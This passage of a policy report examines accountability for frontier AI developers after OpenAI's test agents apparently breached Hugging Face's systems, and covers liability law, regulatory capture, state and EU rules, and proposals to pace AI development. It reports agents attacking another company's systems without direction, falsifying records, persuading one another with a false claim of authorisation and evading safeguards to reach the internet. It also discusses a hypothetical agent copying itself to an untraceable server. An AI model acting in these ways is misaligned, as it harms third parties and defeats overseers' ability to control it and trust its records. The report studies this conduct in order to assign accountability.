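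Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that commercial pressure led OpenAI to restart the tests on 7 July. OpenAI did say afterwards that its stricter controls slowed research, and it paused some training. The number of agents had a clearer effect. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and together they achieved things that no single agent could have. Few organisations have enough computing power to run that many, so the concentration of AI development contributed in this sense. Hugging Face's dependence on OpenAI did not contribute, because Hugging Face used open-source models to find and contain the intrusion.

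METR's investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but it had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the warning in May, and the investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

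METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The volume of material also forced it to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. The agents under investigation had successfully falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, all on a small scale, and agents' detailed logs help a forum only if the agents cannot edit them.

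### The agents' act or the company's

OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Critics think this kind of language protects the company. In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann (2026) asks why reports describe an "investigation of agents' behavior" rather than OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face. He writes that if employees of his own company, Netlify, launched an attack by accident, he could hardly blame the cloud computing platform.

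Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the argument in more detail in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and 29 July, when OpenAI found the last active copy of the models involved. During that time, people decided to let a test continue, to restart it and to run it under looser rules. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents. They fear that investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved will treat an ordinary failure of safeguards as a mystery, which would help the company's defence. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings bear on whether employees can act as a check on their employer, though they do not establish OpenAI's reasons.

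OpenAI's own figures support part of this criticism. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a defensible reason to leave these out of the July tests, since it wanted to know what the models could do at their most dangerous.

But the agents' behaviour is also part of the explanation. Agents with the same tools and message board acted differently. Some refused to join because they judged the attack unethical, and one hesitated until another agent wrote that it had authorisation. An inquiry that looked only at management decisions would miss these differences, which might make the next safeguards worse. Saying that OpenAI "attacked" Hugging Face could also mislead, because it suggests that somebody at OpenAI wanted the attack, which no published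 evidence shows.

The two descriptions conflict only if explaining what caused the harm also settles who must answer for it. On Kiener's view, a contributor with a duty to guard against a type of harm must answer even for results she did not control. OpenAI built the agents, gave them the tasks and had the power to switch them off. It can therefore describe the agents' reasoning in full and still owe Hugging Face an answer. The description becomes an evasion, which Nissenbaum calls using the computer as a scapegoat, when the company offers it instead of explaining its own decisions. OpenAI's August report describes many of these decisions, including the staff's advice not to stop the test, but does not explain why they gave that advice.

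Legal responsibility for harm caused by AI mostly falls on the company. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, which for negligence includes showing that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026) points out that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as breaches by AI agents become more common.

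Intent is harder to establish. The main US law against computer hacking requires it, but no court has decided how to show it when a program breaks in without a person's instruction. Rieke's fellow panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic, whose models breached three companies' systems, has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Developers have an interest in that question staying open, but lawyers without such an interest agree that parts of it are unsettled.

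The first lawsuit over the breach uses both approaches. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in a California court on 29 September. The group alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", and it wants a court order against such conduct. California's government sued on 16 November, and two US senators have proposed a law to make companies liable when their agents hack others. Both lawsuits are at an early stage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

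Even under a rule that always holds the company responsible, more than one company may be at fault. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another business during a test because Irregular, an outside testing firm, had mistakenly given the model internet access. A court might hold both companies responsible, since Meta built the model and chose Irregular, and Irregular set up the test.

California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays for it with money that only it controls, so nobody can trace its maker. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, acknowledges that nobody has documented such a system. If one appeared, attributing its actions to the company that made it would not help a court or other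 forum that could not identify that company.

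## Whether a few developers are easier to hold to account

If a court cannot find an agent's maker, it cannot hold anyone to account for what the agent did. This is likely to happen more often when there are more developers, which is the best argument for concentration. If a few large companies are much easier to find, inspect and penalise than thousands of small ones, that advantage could outweigh the losses concentration causes. Premise 6, that no such advantage makes up for those losses, would then be false.

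### The advantages of a short list

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five companies that develop frontier models. A regulator with 100 inspectors could station 20 at each company. If 2,000 developers had models of similar power, each inspector would have to watch 20 developers.

Large companies can also pay for the harm they do. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would remove a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. A developer with $20 billion would have to pay the full damages, so it has good reason to buy the safeguard. A developer with only $20 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million and it saves money by going without. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

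A provider that runs its model on its own computers can also withdraw it from every customer, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

American legislators have tried to use these advantages by regulating only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require some companies to hire licensed outside assessors. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, this requirement would apply only to companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

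Having only a few developers therefore helps a forum identify the responsible one, spend enough time on it and get compensation for victims. It does much less to get information out of a company or make a regulator use its powers. Horizon and Facebook's News Feed both did harm for years even though everyone knew who ran them.

### When companies help write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

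David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspects AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. On 12 September 2026, the heads of several leading developers endorsed slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Both companies have since slowed some of their work, which meets part of his challenge. But a company can make a real sacrifice and still ask for a law that favours it, so the text of the proposals is better evidence of regulatory capture than the companies' motives.

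In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan points out that under this plan, the government's testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it tests. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed regulator would therefore lose its influence when releases came fastest. Khan also warns that audits and compulsory tests could add costs for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. OpenAI promises in the blueprint to avoid this but does not say how large a company must be before the rules apply, or who pays.

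Amuse on X makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, that a shortage of licensed assessors could limit which companies are allowed to compete. This problem seems less serious, since the shortage would at first affect the richest companies. A growing rival would face it only after passing $5 billion in revenue.

Concentration has both harmed and helped oversight in aviation, which Amodei takes as a model for regulating AI. Boeing and Airbus make most large passenger jets. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. A House committee concluded in 2020 that this arrangement involved conflicts of interest, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Yet because regulators knew who had made the planes and airlines knew where each one was, regulators around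 the world were able to ground the whole fleet within days of the second crash, in March 2019.

### Companies too important to punish

In 2002 a criminal case destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. Three years later KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid $456 million and reformed. Many observers thought the prosecutors avoided a trial because they feared leaving only three firms.

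AI regulators could face the same difficulty. If hospitals, banks and benefits agencies all depend on one provider, a court that shut it down would harm their patients, customers and claimants. Financial commitments add to the pressure not to suspend a provider. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. A long suspension would leave Anthropic owing that money with less revenue to pay it.

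So far, however, the US government has not treated Anthropic as too important to punish. It restricted two of the company's models in June and excluded its products from the defence department. One federal judge found that the department's main order was retaliation for public criticism. The danger in that case was that officials used their power for a bad reason, and a rule against being too lenient would not prevent that.

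### Small models and open models

Defenders of the proposed laws can answer Sacks that a rule exempting small developers hardly protects large ones. But small models also carry risk.

In June Amodei's company proposed to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for each active parameter (adjustable number) in the model and each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

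6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models of the time. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues more generally that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more small companies that cannot afford to comply, which would strengthen the complaint about capture.

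Supporters of open-weight models doubt that a few developers should control the technology. Any researcher can test an open-weight model without asking permission, and customers can keep a version that no provider can change. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with other tools. They found too little research to measure this risk for most kinds of misuse. Today's models are far more capable, so that finding may no longer be reassuring, but marginal risk is still a sensible test.

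Open weights give outsiders only part of the information they need. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that developers disclose very little about how they build their models, whether or not they release the weights.

How much open models weaken accountability depends on who uses them. If a benefits agency runs one and wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows whom to complain to, and the agency can correct the decision. But when an anonymous criminal removes the safeguards from a copy and uses it to attack a hospital, there may be nobody to question and no way to recall the copy. Concentration therefore helps more against deliberate misuse than against the administrative errors that have caused most of the documented harm.

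### What outsiders could require in December 2026

No US federal law yet regulates the development of frontier models. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, which Common Dreams calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

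Embedded evaluators also depend on the companies' consent. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators do not have all the employee-like access that was promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property, though he still thinks letting evaluators in is good. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers alone cannot change a company's behaviour. Somebody must also set standards, tell those affected about failed tests and compel the company to fix the fault.

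State law goes further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much about every ten minutes. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its separate safety policy, so the document the law requires may not be the one the company follows.

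New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315. Business Standard notes that the California and New York laws do not limit how quickly models can improve.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum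 would be $1.5 billion. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them against a company on which European businesses depend.

Product liability law, unlike these rules, is meant to compensate victims directly. American courts apply existing state law, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT will test how well it fits AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. But the directive covers injury and property damage, so someone who wrongly lost a benefit or a job would usually have to rely on other laws.

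Employees are often the first to know of a problem. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The warning added to the pressure on Congress to act. But employees can lose their jobs for speaking out, and only those with savings or other offers can easily take the risk. OpenAI has not fully explained why it dismissed three safety researchers. Even if it had good reasons, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking out.

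Anthropic has also had to answer to shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq in November. US law requires public companies to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. Common Dreams cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. Such warnings are useful, but securities law protects people who lose money on the shares. A shareholder might even benefit if Anthropic took a risk with everyone else's safety and the gamble succeeded.

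The table sets each mechanism against the five conditions of accountability.

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Conditions it helps to meet | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Identifiable actor, some information | Legal consequences, remedy |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Information, time and competence | Power to stop a model, remedy |
| State laws | California's in force, New York's from January, Illinois's passed | Information, modest consequences | Remedy for the person harmed |
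| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August | Information, competence, consequences | Remedy, and a record of enforcement |
| Product liability | US state law in force, new EU rules from 9 December | Consequences, remedy | Action before the harm occurs |
| Employee dissent | Some legal protection | Information, competence | Consequences, remedy |
| Stock-market disclosure | Applies to Anthropic since November | Information, consequences from investors | Remedy for anyone else |

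The mechanisms together cover all five conditions, but they do not work well together. For example, an embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous fault has no power to stop the release, and a court that awards damages may never see what the evaluator found.

### The calls to slow down

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier AI capability and creating an international inspectorate, while exempting smaller and open-source models from licences and audits. By 2026, many people inside AI companies wanted governments to act.

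In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so even people near the top of these companies thought they needed outside help. Fist and colleagues agreed that governments should prepare but were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would exceed the harm from bad regulation.

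In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours.

President Donald Trump refused two days later. According to WLRN, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Stigler would answer that they seek it when they expect it to hurt their rivals more. Trump thought the rules would ruin the leading companies, while Sacks thought they would protect them. Either could be right, depending on what the rules required.

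In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, accept outside testing, and give embedded evaluators broad access. Authorities could block models that posed unacceptable risks or did not meet safety standards matched to their capability. He also proposed a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor.

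Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay that proposed limits based partly on perplexity. OpenAI also asked for shared standards so that cautious companies do not lose out, and complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give these tasks to public authorities and assessors they license. Only his proposal includes a forum, in the sense used in this report's definition of accountability.

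### How much a waiting period would slow AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, and in its full form humans are not involved. To keep it under control, Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will not use a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors during those 14 days, though it may use the model for safety and security research.

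A simple model shows what such a wait would do. Suppose the next generation would take W days to develop with existing AI tools, and a new model does the same work s times as fast. Without a wait, development takes W/s days. If the company has to use the old tools for the first d days, it takes

d + (W − d)/s days.

The table assumes that W is 240.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
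|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 120 | 127 | 150 | 165 |
| 8 times | 30 | 42 | 83 | 109 |

A wait matters most when AI would otherwise speed up research a lot, which is when people would most need the time. With an eightfold speed-up, a 90-day wait more than triples the development time, but development still takes less than half of the original 240 days. This supports Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who called the proposed periods "too fast" and said they would not stop progress from accelerating, as Common Dreams reports. Real research also has to wait for computing power and long experiments, so the overall speed-up would probably be smaller than the speed-up a model provides on any one task.

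A benefits agency that needs sixteen weeks to test a new version would also gain little from the wait, which is shorter than that. The wait restricts only research on the next model, so the provider could sell the new version immediately.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. Assessors paid by the companies would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other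 federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought this would make it very hard for the government to halt a model. The government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, the judge would give no weight to the regulator's opinion, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The draft also seemed intended to stop states from halting a model themselves, but a drafting error left that clause without effect.

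Wiblin admits that Anthropic has reason to fear broad federal powers, given its disputes with the Trump administration. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that one unwilling official could not keep a case out of court.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that any override of state law should be narrow and come in exchange for a stronger national standard. He also said the draft preserved liability under state common law, and that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and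 regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Wiblin replied that this still would not let a state order a shutdown. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. In his November essay, he wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. By the end of November he was much harsher, praising Amodei's new essay but telling readers to judge Anthropic by its actions, since the draft was the only federal bill it had supported. Anthropic's record is more mixed than that suggests. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company lobbied in 2025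 against an attempt to override state AI laws.

The episode is some of the best evidence for capture, because a company drafted limits on the power to stop it and showed them to legislators in private. It is also evidence that a developer's prominence helps those who hold it to account. Reporters obtained the text, experts read it within days, and Anthropic promised changes. A private draft from one of 2,000 obscure developers might have attracted no attention, though it would also have had less chance of becoming law.

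### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to any scheme that depends on testing. A ban avoids part of the problem, but it needs a definition of superintelligence, and regulators would still have to test models to enforce it.

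Others fear the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is a repost, so it is weak evidence of the wider reaction. Le Pogam also thought that rules only the largest companies could afford to follow would let them shut out competitors. Amodei does ask for clear procedures before authorities block a model, but the order against Fable 5 came without a detailed explanation, which shows that the worry about officials is reasonable.

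The objection about China applies to both pauses and bans. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind there, and Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months or less. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up at least about an eighth of that lead, and perhaps a quarter. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models, but that would need China's cooperation.

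Trump can also veto a bill. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and will take over in January. Wiblin gives them 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could still attach popular measures to the defence budget and question company staff under oath. Compelled testimony would give Congress information that the companies can now withhold.

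### What the pauses show

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after one of them evaded safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its behaviour. Business Standard reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, while smaller research projects continue.

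These decisions are evidence that a company can slow down despite competition, but they were limited. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it was supposed to start training their successor, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. The public gains little time if one company waits and its rivals do not.

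The pauses were not a form of accountability either. Each company decided when to stop, which work to exempt and what would justify starting again. The companies explained their decisions publicly and critics could question them, but nobody outside could have required either pause or penalised a company for ending it early. Such voluntary restraint lasts as long as a company's leaders want it to and can afford it. Amodei seems to accept this, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

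In the June order against Anthropic's models, an outside authority stopped the company but did not explain its decision to the customers who lost access. Accountability would require both the power to order a stop and a duty to justify using it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer by letting the commerce secretary restrict a company in an emergency and giving the company a right to have the order reviewed.

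Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Evaluators inside the company may have their own opinion of that work by then, but no American law requires Anthropic to wait for their approval.
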